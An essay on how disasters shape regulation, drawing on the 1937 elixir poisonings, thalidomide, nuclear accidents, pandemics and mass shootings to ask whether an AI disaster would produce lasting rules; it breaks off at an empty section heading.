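The drug poisonings of 1937 killed about a hundred people, while more than 30,000 Americans died on the roads that year. Yet Congress required safety evidence for new drugs within nine months of the poisonings and set no federal safety standards for cars until 1966.

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic offers an explanation for this kind of mismatch. He reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards. Experts' ratings followed annual deaths fairly closely, but other people's did not. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power the riskiest of thirty activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. Two qualities explained much of the difference. One was dread, which people felt towards hazards that seemed uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and unfairly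 distributed. The other was a sense of the unknown, which came from hazards that seemed new and poorly understood, or whose harm was invisible or delayed.

Slovic concluded that people treat an accident as a signal of how likely the next one is and how bad it could be. A train crash that kills many people may change very little, because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can change a great deal if people take it as a sign of worse to come. His main example was Three Mile Island, the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania, which killed no one but cost the nuclear industry enormously.

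The elixir had this quality to an unusual degree. Patients had taken it for complaints as ordinary as a sore throat, the label did not mention the solvent, and no law stopped another company from making the same mistake with another drug. A parent could reasonably see the deaths as a warning about every new medicine in the shops. An AI "warning shot" would likewise require people to infer a larger danger from a small harm. But Slovic was measuring what people fear, which does not explain how that fear leads to a statute.

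### Who took up the cause

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to study what happens between the alarm and the legislation. Under his full definition, a focusing event need not do much harm itself if it reveals the possibility of greater harm later, but the harm must fall on a particular place or group of people.

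Officials and the public learn of a focusing event at the same time, which matters politically. On technical subjects, companies and officials usually know about problems first and can settle them quietly, or describe them in reassuring terms before the public hears of them. A sudden public disaster takes away that head start. Groups that have been losing the argument gain the most, because they can now point to an example everyone knows.

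Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events changed the leading issues on the agenda in their field. They could also lead interest groups to mobilise. Groups that wanted change tried to present the event as part of a wider problem, while their opponents tried to keep the issue narrow. Much depended on whether an organised group was already there to make use of the event. Seismologists and engineers had formed a community that could use an earthquake to argue for research and safer buildings. There was no comparable group for hurricanes, and after a hurricane Congress talked mostly about relief.

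The 1937 poisonings fit the definition fairly well, although the deaths were spread over several weeks and many places. Massengill's owner tried to play the matter down, saying he regretted the deaths but did not feel his company was responsible. According to the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, mothers of young victims wrote to President Roosevelt and women's organisations rallied behind the strongest possible law. Cavers describes these organisations as persistent supporters of reform since the winter of 1933–34. Fourteen of them had publicly criticised the Senate's bill in March 1937, months before anyone took the elixir.

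### The bill that was waiting

The women's organisations needed a bill to support, and John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why one so often exists. Kingdon, a political scientist, conducted 247 interviews between 1976 and 1979 with people in and around the US government who worked on health or transport. He came to see policymaking as three mostly separate streams. In one, people notice problems through statistics, complaints or disasters. In another, specialists in agencies, universities and congressional offices refine proposals for years, whether or not anyone important is interested. The third is politics, which includes elections, public moods and lobbying, and follows its own timetable.

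A change in problems or politics usually opens the policy window in which the streams can meet, and somebody has to act before it closes. Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs. They invest time and reputation in a proposal and attach it to whatever problem has captured attention, so the solution is often written first, and its advocate waits for a suitable problem. Kingdon also found that a crisis seldom achieves much alone. It has more effect when it confirms an existing worry or when a similar event soon follows. His interviewees mentioned crises more often in transport than in health, partly, he suggested, because a plane crash kills many people at once, while illness kills them one at a time.

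The drug bill dated from the spring of 1933, when Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, got Roosevelt's approval to replace the 1906 law. A small group of officials and outside lawyers, including Cavers, drafted the new one. According to *Part II* of the FDA's own history, reformers wanted control of cosmetics, medical devices and advertising, a ban on false claims of cures, and a clear right to inspect factories. Royal Copeland, a senator and doctor who had once been New York's health commissioner, introduced the bill on 12 June and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

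Reformers also had evidence of the problem. The FDA put together an exhibition of useless, harmful and occasionally lethal products that it could not stop, which a columnist named the "Chamber of Horrors". But reformers lacked political support. Drug makers objected, as did apple growers, who feared stricter limits on pesticide residue, and publishers worried about losing advertisements. Copeland made repeated concessions, and the Senate weakened the bill further in 1935 by voting 44 to 29 to limit the seizure of misbranded goods. In 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against letting the FDA police even advertisements that affected health, and the bill died. A new version passed the Senate in March 1937 and was waiting in the House when the poisonings began.

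Copeland then acted much as we would expect from Kingdon's theory. In a short session at the end of 1937, he introduced a separate bill to keep new drugs off the market until the government found them "not unsafe". Representative Virgil Chapman introduced a fuller version in the House, and a committee there added it to the main bill. Copeland's own version passed the Senate without debate in May 1938, even though legislators had spent five years arguing over almost everything else.

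| Provision | Bill of 1933 | Act of 1938 | Effect of the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of safety before a new drug goes on sale | No | Yes | Decisive; Copeland and Chapman proposed it afterwards |
| Control of cosmetics | Yes | Yes | None needed; already in the bill |
| Control of advertising by the FDA | Yes | No | None; supporters lost this fight five months after the deaths |
| Several official quality grades for each food | Yes | No | None; Copeland had given this up in 1934 |
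| Seizing a misbranded product in many places at once | Yes | In some cases, including danger to health | Unclear; the dispute went back to 1935 |

Cavers believed that even the strongest earlier version of the bill might not have prevented the poisonings. It would have given officials better grounds to seize the medicine once people were dying, but it did not require anyone to test a drug before selling it. The drafters' task in 1933 was to improve the existing system, in which the FDA mostly acted after a violation. Looking back in 1938, Cavers thought a full licensing system would protect consumers much better if it could be made to work. But the fight over the bill had convinced him that Congress would not have accepted one, and he doubted that the science was ready. The deaths therefore made possible a measure that its natural supporters had not asked for.

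The law was still modest. A company had to send the government its evidence that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after sixty days if officials didn't object. The company did not have to prove that the drug worked. The American Council on Science and Health overstates the law's reach when it calls this virtually unrestricted control over new drugs.

The disaster gave reformers little help on other subjects. In March 1938 Congress gave control of advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which had lobbied hard for the job but could do little to most offenders except order them to stop. Apple growers nearly wrecked the rest of the reform by persuading a House committee to let any of more than eighty district courts suspend a regulation for the whole country. The agriculture secretary, Henry Wallace, said he would rather keep the old law. The House passed the bill with the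 growers' clause anyway on 1 June, and only last-minute negotiations with the Senate softened the clause. Roosevelt signed the Act on 25 June.

### How long attention lasts

Had those negotiations failed, reformers might have had to start again with a public that had moved on. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, describes how attention to a domestic problem rises and falls in five stages:

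1. The problem exists, often at its worst, but only experts and a few interest groups are alarmed.
2. A dramatic event or some other cause alarms the public, which is also confident that the government can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest declines as some people become discouraged, others avoid the subject because it frightens them, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually reaching its second stage.
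5. The problem remains in the background and occasionally returns to the news.

The economist Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle. They hurt a minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, while a majority or a powerful minority benefits from their causes. They are also unexciting, or have become so. Unsafe medicines fit this description reasonably well. Most harm from AI short of a general catastrophe would too, since many people use the systems and few would be victims of any one failure.

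Reformers have little time, because support is broadest in the second stage of the cycle, before people have thought about what they would have to give up. A proposal that still needs two years of drafting will arrive after opponents have worked that out. But Downs argued that agencies and programmes created at the peak almost always survive and usually go on having some effect. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran the federal campaign against poverty that began in 1964. President Nixon began to dismantle the office the year after Downs wrote, but several of its programmes, including the Head Start preschools, moved elsewhere and carried on.

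Downs relied on his impressions, which others later tested. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) counted 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks tended to come during the height of public concern or just after it. In five areas, activity after the peak averaged 66 per cent more than before. This supports the idea that a burst of attention has lasting effects, but the paper's table shows no such rise for housing, which peaked in the 1940s. The figures also count replacing one agency with another as activity, whether or not the new one does any good.

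The drug law shows how much a surviving institution can matter. FDA officials were still using the new requirement every working day after most Americans had forgotten about the elixir. According to Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency documents how officials looked for chances to widen their influence over medicine. Reason, a libertarian organisation, regards that as a warning. For someone who wants strong regulation, it is an argument for creating an agency while attention lasts and letting it improve its powers later.

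### How much did the deaths cause?

In the simplest telling, a tragedy shocks the public and the public forces politicians to act. The FDA's short account, *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?*, describes growing national outrage and calls the deaths "the tipping point".

Cavers, however, wrote that the bill never attracted wide public attention in its five years. As far as he could find, it reached the front page of the *New York Times* only once, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the law passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. Cavers admitted he was biased, and he was describing coverage of the bill rather than of the deaths, which newspapers did report. Even so, his account suggests that a disaster can change a law without a mass movement if it makes one clause too embarrassing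 to oppose.

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 Act to examine how much such tragedies cause. They observe that scholars routinely say regulation follows a crisis. This view competes with capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation to suit themselves. Nobody can know what a disaster caused without some idea of what Congress would have done otherwise.

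Cavers thought that some version of the 1938 law was nearly always likely to pass, because the industries feared that defeating it outright would lose them their customers' good will, so they aimed for a weak law instead. If he was right, the deaths did not decide whether a law passed. They do seem to have decided part of its content, since no earlier version required safety evidence for new drugs, and Cavers, who seldom made dramatic claims, held the tragedy directly responsible for that provision.

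The deaths' effect on timing is harder to judge. The House ignored the bill for most of 1937, then passed it in June 1938. The deaths happened in between, but so did the decision to give authority over advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which settled the dispute that had defeated the bill in 1936. Either could explain why the House acted, and both probably contributed.

### Thalidomide and the wrong bill

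A quarter of a century later, another disaster rescued a bill, though the bill was less closely related to the disaster. In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on why medicines cost so much. His 1961 bill would have made drug companies share their patents with competitors after three years. By June 1962 other senators had removed most of what he wanted.

Meanwhile thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept asking the company for more evidence instead of approving the drug. The *Washington Post* told her story in July 1962. By October Congress had passed a revised version of Kefauver's bill, still without the patent clauses, and no one voted against it. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as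 well as safe, and they could not sell it until the FDA explicitly approved it.

Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who oppose the 1962 rules, see this as opportunism. They point out, in a passage reproduced in Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, that thalidomide did relieve anxiety and morning sickness but was unsafe, and that the FDA had been able to reject unsafe drugs since 1938. Their full article (Cato Institute, 2024) adds that the agency learned of the birth defects when everyone else did, and that the American company withdrew its application once the danger was apparent.

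They are right that requiring proof of effectiveness addressed a different problem from the one thalidomide raised. But they leave out that the 1962 law also tightened the rules for drug trials, and the company had already given doctors about 2.5 million thalidomide tablets in a loosely supervised trial. Still, a legislator responding only to thalidomide would probably have written a narrower law. Congress passed a broader one because Kefauver's hearings had already produced it.

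### What the theory predicts

Together, these accounts imply a testable prediction that after a disaster, legislators will mostly choose among existing proposals, and the groups pushing them will mostly have organised beforehand. The bills already pending would therefore be a good guide to the likely contents of an American AI law passed after a catastrophe.

Most of the 1938 Act supports the prediction, and so does the 1962 law. The requirement for safety evidence fits less clearly, because Copeland and Chapman wrote it after the deaths. But the idea was not new, since the government had begun licensing vaccines and similar products in 1902, after contaminated ones killed children. The prediction holds if "proposals that exist" includes rules that a government already applies to something similar. It would fail if disasters regularly produced laws whose main provisions nobody had suggested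 before.

Campaigns against genetically modified crops support the same conclusion. Opponents had been organising since the 1980s, which helped them take advantage of events in 1997 and 1998 that made their movement grow. The European Union then approved no new modified crops until 2004. None of the events of 1997 and 1998 had injured anyone, so a prepared movement may not need a disaster. However, nobody keeps a comparable record of movements that prepared for years and never got such an opportunity, so it is hard to say how much preparation improves a movement's chances.

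The theory's main weakness is that it can explain either outcome of a disaster after the fact, so it predicts neither. If a law passes, a historian can say that the window was open and a skilled entrepreneur used it, and if none passes, that the window was closed or that nobody was ready when it opened. Any of these explanations may be true, but the theory doesn't tell us in advance which to expect. Birkland implicitly acknowledges the problem by writing about "potential" focusing events, since an event counts as a focusing event only once people have paid attention to it. In a draft conference paper, Birkland (2019) went further and questioned whether an event with a definite time and place leaves people any less uncertain about what caused it.

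Kingdon's three streams can still guide a forecast if the forecaster writes down beforehand which proposals are ready, who supports them and what stands in their way. Counting only disasters that led to famous laws would make the forecast look better than it is. A fair test needs a list of disasters drawn up by someone who didn't know what governments did next.

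## How often do disasters lead to lasting rules?

Lists of disasters that led to laws don't show how often disasters do so, because the people who compile them start from famous laws and work back, leaving out every disaster that changed nothing. Statisticians call this selection bias. Safety engineers like to say that their rules are written in blood, and some are. The sinking of the *Titanic* in 1912 prompted the first international convention on safety at sea, and a fire that killed 146 workers at the Triangle shirt factory in 1911 led New York to rewrite its factory laws. But if a country has a hundred disasters and ten of them lead to major laws, someone who starts from those laws will find a disaster behind each one and may conclude that disasters reliably produce laws, even though ninety of the hundred produced none.

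Some disasters produce rules that don't last. In April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off an explosion that killed fifteen people. The US Environmental Protection Agency took until January 2017 to tighten its rules on preventing chemical accidents. Under a new president, the agency delayed the changes, then withdrew most of them in 2019, partly because federal investigators had concluded that somebody started the fire on purpose. In 2024, under the next president, it brought many of them back and added more. None of these versions covered ammonium nitrate, the chemical that exploded.

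Comparing similar disasters reduces selection bias but does not remove it. *Policy Shock*, edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues, covers regulation after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and includes the chapter *Focusing Events, Risk, and Regulation* (2017). Comparing several accidents of one kind can help explain why governments reacted differently to them. But scholars tend to choose famous accidents, so these comparisons cannot be used to estimate how often disasters lead to rules.

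### A test across 85 countries

For natural hazards, the international database EM-DAT offers a fairer list. It includes any event that killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led a government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (2021), Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues used 10,976 of these events, from 1970 to 2011, to examine whether countries that had suffered more later improved their policies more.

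Nohrstedt and his colleagues measured policy using grades that governments had given themselves under a United Nations framework. Every two years, officials scored their country from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. The researchers averaged each country's scores for 2007–2011 and subtracted that average from the one for 2011–2015. They compared this change with the severity of the country's disasters in 2007–2011, relative to what was normal for that country. A country whose economic losses were three times its thirty-year average got a severity score of 3.

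They found almost no relationship between disasters and improvement. Countries with unusually frequent or severe disasters improved, if anything, slightly less than the others. The result held whether disasters were measured by deaths, people affected, economic losses or number of events, and it held for both rich and poor countries.

Countries varied widely around the average. Chile and Japan both had enormous losses in the period, Chile from the 2010 earthquake and Japan from the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, which also wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant. Chile then reported the second-largest improvement of all 85 countries, while Japan reported none. Because 63 of the 85 countries reported some improvement over those years, many that had just had a disaster would have improved without it. Chile's improvement alone is therefore weak evidence that disasters lead to reform.

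The study has weaknesses, most of which Nohrstedt and colleagues acknowledge. Governments scored themselves, and countries that started with high scores had less room to improve, although starting scores did not affect the result. The 22 activities also leave out many kinds of reform, so Japan scored zero even though it replaced its discredited nuclear regulator in 2012. And an event that kills ten people in a country of fifty million is hardly a focusing event, so the study could miss a few disasters that did transform policy among thousands that got little attention outside their region.

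Floods and storms are also familiar, which in Slovic's terms makes them poor signals of worse to come. A disaster caused by a new technology might alarm people more. The result therefore does not give the odds for AI, but anyone who expects an AI disaster to lead to better policy needs a reason to think it will turn out like Chile's earthquake rather than Japan's. In Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021), Nohrstedt suggested looking for such reasons in the politics that follow a disaster.

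### What legislatures do after mass shootings

Mass shootings in the United States allow a closer look at those politics because they are sudden, get enormous publicity, and happen in some states and years and not in others for reasons that have little to do with the legislature's plans. In *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019) collected all 20,409 gun bills introduced in the fifty state legislatures between 1990 and 2014, of which 3,199, or roughly one in six, became law. They also collected data on 169 shootings that killed at least four people, three or more of them unrelated to the killer, and had nothing to do with gangs or other crimes. They compared the change in lawmaking in states that had just had a shooting with the change in all the other states.

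In the year after a mass shooting, legislators introduced about 15 per cent more gun bills, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Mass shootings account for only 0.13 per cent of American gun deaths, but each death in one had roughly the same effect on the number of bills as 125 ordinary gun murders, though the researchers call that estimate imprecise. More television coverage was associated with more bills. So far, these findings are what Birkland and Kingdon would lead us to expect.

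The number of new laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a shooting where Republicans controlled the legislature. The researchers found no significant change in either direction where Democrats were in control, and no significant overall effect on laws that tightened restrictions.

Republican legislators saw themselves as responding to the killings. After a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018, the state decided to let trained teachers carry guns. One Republican legislator said killers would no longer know when somebody was there to shoot back. People who believe that armed citizens stop murderers will see a massacre as proof that too few people were armed. Luca and colleagues add that supporters of gun rights were much better organised in those years. Gun-control organisations had less than a tenth as many members as the National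 Rifle Association, the main gun-rights group.

A disaster might not settle the argument about AI, because people can agree that an event was terrible and still disagree about whether to respond with less of the technology or more. If an AI system took down a power grid, some people would want to restrict such systems and others would want better AI to defend the grid. Whoever held power would probably do what they already favoured.

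The evidence for the doubling is limited. The researchers hired people to classify each law, from a summary, as tightening restrictions, loosening them or neither. Two people read each summary, and they agreed only 52 per cent of the time, so the findings about whether laws tightened or loosened restrictions rest on 37 per cent of the laws. Very large shootings may also have a different effect. After shootings that killed ten or more people, laws that tightened restrictions did increase under both parties, although this comes from only eleven cases. This fits what happened in Florida, where weeks after Parkland the Republican legislature also raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21 and let courts take guns from people they judged dangerous.

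The method also misses changes that affect the whole country at once. In May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Poliquin wrote soon afterwards that states kept changing their gun laws after mass shootings even though Congress had not acted. That June, Congress passed its first significant gun law in nearly thirty years, with votes from both parties.

### What voters reward

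Politicians who want to prevent the next disaster also face a problem with voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) matched federal spending in more than three thousand American counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested separately whether the president's party did better in counties that had received more relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, and in counties that had received more preparedness spending, such as money for flood defences.

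Voters rewarded disaster relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending produced no detectable gain, even when officials started and finished the project within one presidential term.

Yet preparedness was a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimate that an extra dollar of it prevented $7.37 of damage over a single four-year election cycle. Flood defences go on working after that, though they wear out, and a dollar saved later is worth less than one saved now. With 4 per cent interest and 6 per cent wear a year, four years' worth of each multiplies up to 1.17 and 1.26, and the total benefit of the dollar is

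7.37 / (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

This is an average for the projects the government chose. If it had picked the best ones first, the next dollar would have done somewhat less good.

Over the period, the government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. When a county suffered more damage, it received more relief, but its preparedness spending did not change significantly. A series of big disasters between 1989 and 1992 seems to have widened the gap. Officials at the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the researchers that critics of the response to those disasters had complained mostly about failures to help the victims. The government responded by paying more relief, going from 11 cents for every dollar of damage in the run-up to the 1988 election to 59 cents by 2004.

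It is less clear why voters behave like this. Relief won votes when it was money paid directly to people but not when it benefited everyone, as clearing debris does, which suggests that people reward a cheque more readily than a shared benefit. Living with danger doesn't seem to make people much more willing to pay for preparation, since those in the fire-prone parts of northern California or on hurricane coasts are no keener to do so than others. The political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty argued in 2019 that voters need not be shortsighted. If they cannot tell whether a prevention project works, it may be reasonable for them to reward only the help they can see.

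More recent work is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparation and could win votes by backing it. Both findings could be true, because people can approve of a policy without voting for anyone because of it. Rules for frontier AI are more like disaster preparation than relief. If they work, nobody will be able to point to the disaster they prevented, and after an AI disaster a government could satisfy most voters by compensating the victims.

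### Oil spills, earthquakes and hurricanes

Birkland's comparison of disasters helps explain why some kinds lead to prevention and others mostly to relief. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska and spilled some 11 million gallons of oil. It killed no one, but pictures of dying seabirds and otters were on television for weeks. Congress had argued for fourteen years over who should pay to clean up oil spills, and Birkland recounts that public outrage broke the deadlock. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which is still in force, made ship owners liable for much more of the cost and required new tankers to have double hulls. The Three Mile Island accident a decade earlier had less concrete results in Congress, partly because the harm was invisible and the two sides in the nuclear debate were already entrenched.

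Birkland also went through the records of Congress section by section to see what witnesses discussed when they testified on earthquakes and hurricanes. According to his lecture slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, most witnesses discussed relief just after an earthquake. When no particular earthquake was the subject, they discussed the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, which Congress had set up in 1977. Hurricanes had no such programme until 2004, and witnesses on hurricanes discussed relief in both situations.

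Even when Congress wrote prevention into law, it provided little money. Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* describes a fund for reducing future damage that Congress created in 1988. Communities could draw on it only after a disaster had hit them, and from 1988 to mid-1996 it paid out less than 2 per cent of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Many of the projects it paid for had little to do with the plans states had drawn up to qualify for the money.

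FEMA tried to do better in 1997 with Project Impact, which helped towns and local businesses prepare for disasters. Seattle took part enthusiastically, and when a strong earthquake struck the region in February 2001, the damage there was fairly small. The new Bush administration ended the project that same year, saying it was ineffective, despite objections from some members of Congress. Many programmes outlive the attention that created them, as Downs said, but in Birkland's account FEMA could end this one easily because it had started it without an order from Congress and few local people defended it. Few disasters had tested the project, so its supporters also had little evidence that it worked.

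### Three nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the example that people most often apply to AI, and it has had three famous accidents with very different results.

At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a cooling fault and a series of operator errors partly melted a reactor core. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people temporarily left their homes. A presidential commission blamed poor training and complacency in the industry and its regulator, and the regulator brought in stricter rules on training and emergency planning.

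The companies that ran American reactors went further by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO sets standards, sends teams of experts to inspect each plant, and shows company heads how their plants compare. Executives whose plants did badly had to face their peers, who had good reason to press them because a second accident anywhere could have ended the whole industry. After Chernobyl, operators in other countries copied the model when they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989.

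After the Three Mile Island accident, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, had experts write voluntary guidelines on how countries should report accidents to their neighbours and help one another, but the accident did not lead to a treaty. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union told nobody, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. That summer, delegates in Vienna spent about four weeks turning the IAEA guidelines into two binding conventions. One requires countries to give notice of an accident that could affect others, and the other covers assistance. Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

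Fukushima was as severe as Chernobyl on the official scale of nuclear accidents, but it led to no new treaty. In September 2011 the members of the IAEA agreed on a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the main treaty on nuclear safety to require countries to improve old reactors as well as new ones. Other governments, including the United States, would not accept this, and in 2015 the countries settled for a declaration.

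| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | Faulty equipment and operators' mistakes | A flawed reactor design and an unsafe test | A tsunami that cut off power for cooling |
| Harm outside the country | Negligible | Fallout over much of Europe | Slight; the wind carried most of the fallout out to sea |
| Result at home | Stricter regulation, and INPO | Changes to Soviet reactors of the same type | A new, more independent regulator |
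| International result | Voluntary guidelines and inspections | Two binding conventions within five months | A non-binding action plan, and a failed attempt to amend a treaty |

Five conditions account for much of the difference in international results: an institution that can bring governments together and draft an agreement, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, compatible government interests, and a remedy that is ready to use. Chernobyl met all five. The Soviet Union already belonged to the IAEA, and the fallout came unmistakably from one reactor and landed on other countries' farms. The new Soviet leadership wanted to look open after a humiliating cover-up, and the guidelines already existed. The harm from Three Mile Island stayed within the United States, so other governments sent observers and revised their own rules. After Fukushima, the IAEA was still there and the cause was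 clear, but few countries had suffered any harm, and several with old reactors did not want to pay for upgrades.

Five conditions can combine in 32 ways, however, and there are perhaps half a dozen famous international cases, so it would be surprising if the conditions did not fit them. The conditions also overlap, since harm that crosses borders often aligns governments' interests. For both reasons, they are more useful as a checklist than as a formula for predicting which disasters will lead to lasting rules.

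The conventions adopted soon after Chernobyl required little of governments, which promised to tell one another about accidents and to consider helping. Nothing in either convention made reactors safer. A treaty on reactor safety came in 1994, eight years after the explosion, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties. If governments responded to an AI disaster in the same way, they might agree within months to report serious incidents to one another but take years to agree on how companies may build AI systems.

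AI meets few of the five conditions. No international body combines the technical knowledge, the membership and the habit of drafting treaties that the IAEA had in 1986. The cause of a failure may be hard to establish, and the leading countries are competing. Harm could easily cross borders, though, since the same models run in many countries.

### Pandemics

Pandemics should be the disasters most likely to produce international rules, since everyone is at risk and the World Health Organization (WHO) has existed since 1948, but the record of the past twenty-five years is odd.

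SARS, a respiratory disease that spread from China in 2003, killed fewer than 800 people. Two years later, governments adopted a thorough revision of the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on reporting outbreaks. The revision required countries to report any event that might become an international emergency, instead of only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members had decided in 1995 to revise the regulations but made slow progress until SARS frightened them.

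The Ebola epidemic in West Africa from 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people. WHO took months to declare an emergency, and review panels called for far-reaching reform. WHO set up a new emergencies programme and a small fund for quick responses, but governments did not agree to any new binding rules.

COVID-19 killed some twenty million people. In December 2021 WHO's members agreed to negotiate a treaty, and in May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which covers prevention, research and fair access to vaccines. WHO cannot enforce it, and the United States, which has left the organisation, takes no part. The hardest question was how to guarantee countries that share samples of a dangerous virus a share of the vaccines developed from them. Negotiators left this to an annex, due to go to WHO's annual assembly in May 2026. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the assembly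 has adopted the annex, and it takes effect only once sixty countries have ratified it. Even on the planned timetable, it is very unlikely to take effect by the end of 2026, nearly seven years after the first cases. Governments agreed a smaller reform sooner, amending WHO's health regulations in 2024.

The number of deaths does not explain these results, since SARS killed the fewest people of the three outbreaks and produced the quickest binding reform. It was over within months and did not divide governments for long, and a revision of the rules was already under way. COVID-19 lasted for years and badly damaged budgets and trust. Rich countries bought vaccines for their own people first, while the United States and China argued over where the virus came from. A disaster can be large enough to damage the cooperation that a treaty needs. Scientists did better than diplomats, sharing genetic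 data within weeks of the first cases and developing vaccines within a year.

The Pandemic Agreement probably exists only because of COVID-19, which supports the disaster argument. SARS and Ebola did not lead to such a treaty, though many officials had wanted one for years. But after twenty million deaths, the treaty still has no enforcement and does not include the United States, so it is hard to see why a Chernobyl-scale AI accident would bring strict controls on frontier AI companies, most of which are American.

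### Agreements without mass deaths

Governments and scientists have sometimes restrained a technology before it killed many people, and three cases are often cited. Like lists of laws passed after deadly disasters, these cases are a biased sample, because people remember them for having succeeded. For each one, it is useful to ask what led people to act without a disaster, and whether AI has anything similar.

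The best-known example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were breaking down this layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The industry fought regulation for a decade. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that set no limits but gave them somewhere to negotiate. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, which had good prospects of selling the substitutes, came out in favour of international limits. The Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, backed a strong treaty after Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the scientific case.

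The ozone hole was a warning shot in the full sense, and it shows that a clear cause is less essential than the five conditions suggest. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. The first version only required countries to halve production over about ten years, but it included regular reviews, and governments tightened it as the evidence and the substitutes improved. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of the substances the protocol covers.

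In AI, as in this case, a small number of companies make the most dangerous product. But while a refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold, nobody has a system that does everything frontier AI does without the risk. A company that found a safer way to build such systems might, like DuPont, start to see strict rules as good for business.

The second case is research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after a colleague telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped. In 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to pause certain kinds of recombinant DNA work. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. About 150 people, most of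 them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

The scientists were few, they knew one another, and nearly all of them worked in universities. NIH could cut off a laboratory's funding without any new law. Congress considered several bills in the late 1970s and passed none. Officials relaxed the rules as experience accumulated and no harm appeared. Critics of Asilomar point out that the scientists were regulating themselves, partly to keep politicians out. Plenty of AI researchers worry as Berg did, but many of them work for companies that raise their own money and would fall behind rivals if they paused. No public agency pays for frontier AI as NIH paid for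 biology, although governments could apply some of the same pressure as large customers or through their control over exports of advanced chips.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit and reserves the Moon for peaceful uses. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it during the Cold War without any disaster in space, though an American nuclear test high above the Pacific in 1962 had put out street lights in Hawaii and crippled several satellites. They had first tried out the ban as a non-binding United Nations resolution in 1963. Neither side was giving up a weapon it badly wanted, because a warhead in orbit was less accurate and harder to control than one on a missile. Each also feared that the other might reach the Moon first and claim it.

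AI is already so valuable to armies and companies that it is too late to ban most of its uses without anyone losing much, but such a ban may still be possible for some. For example, governments could agree to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, since no nuclear power has much to gain from handing those decisions to AI, and each would be safer if its rivals also left them to humans.

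## When has the reaction to a disaster done harm?

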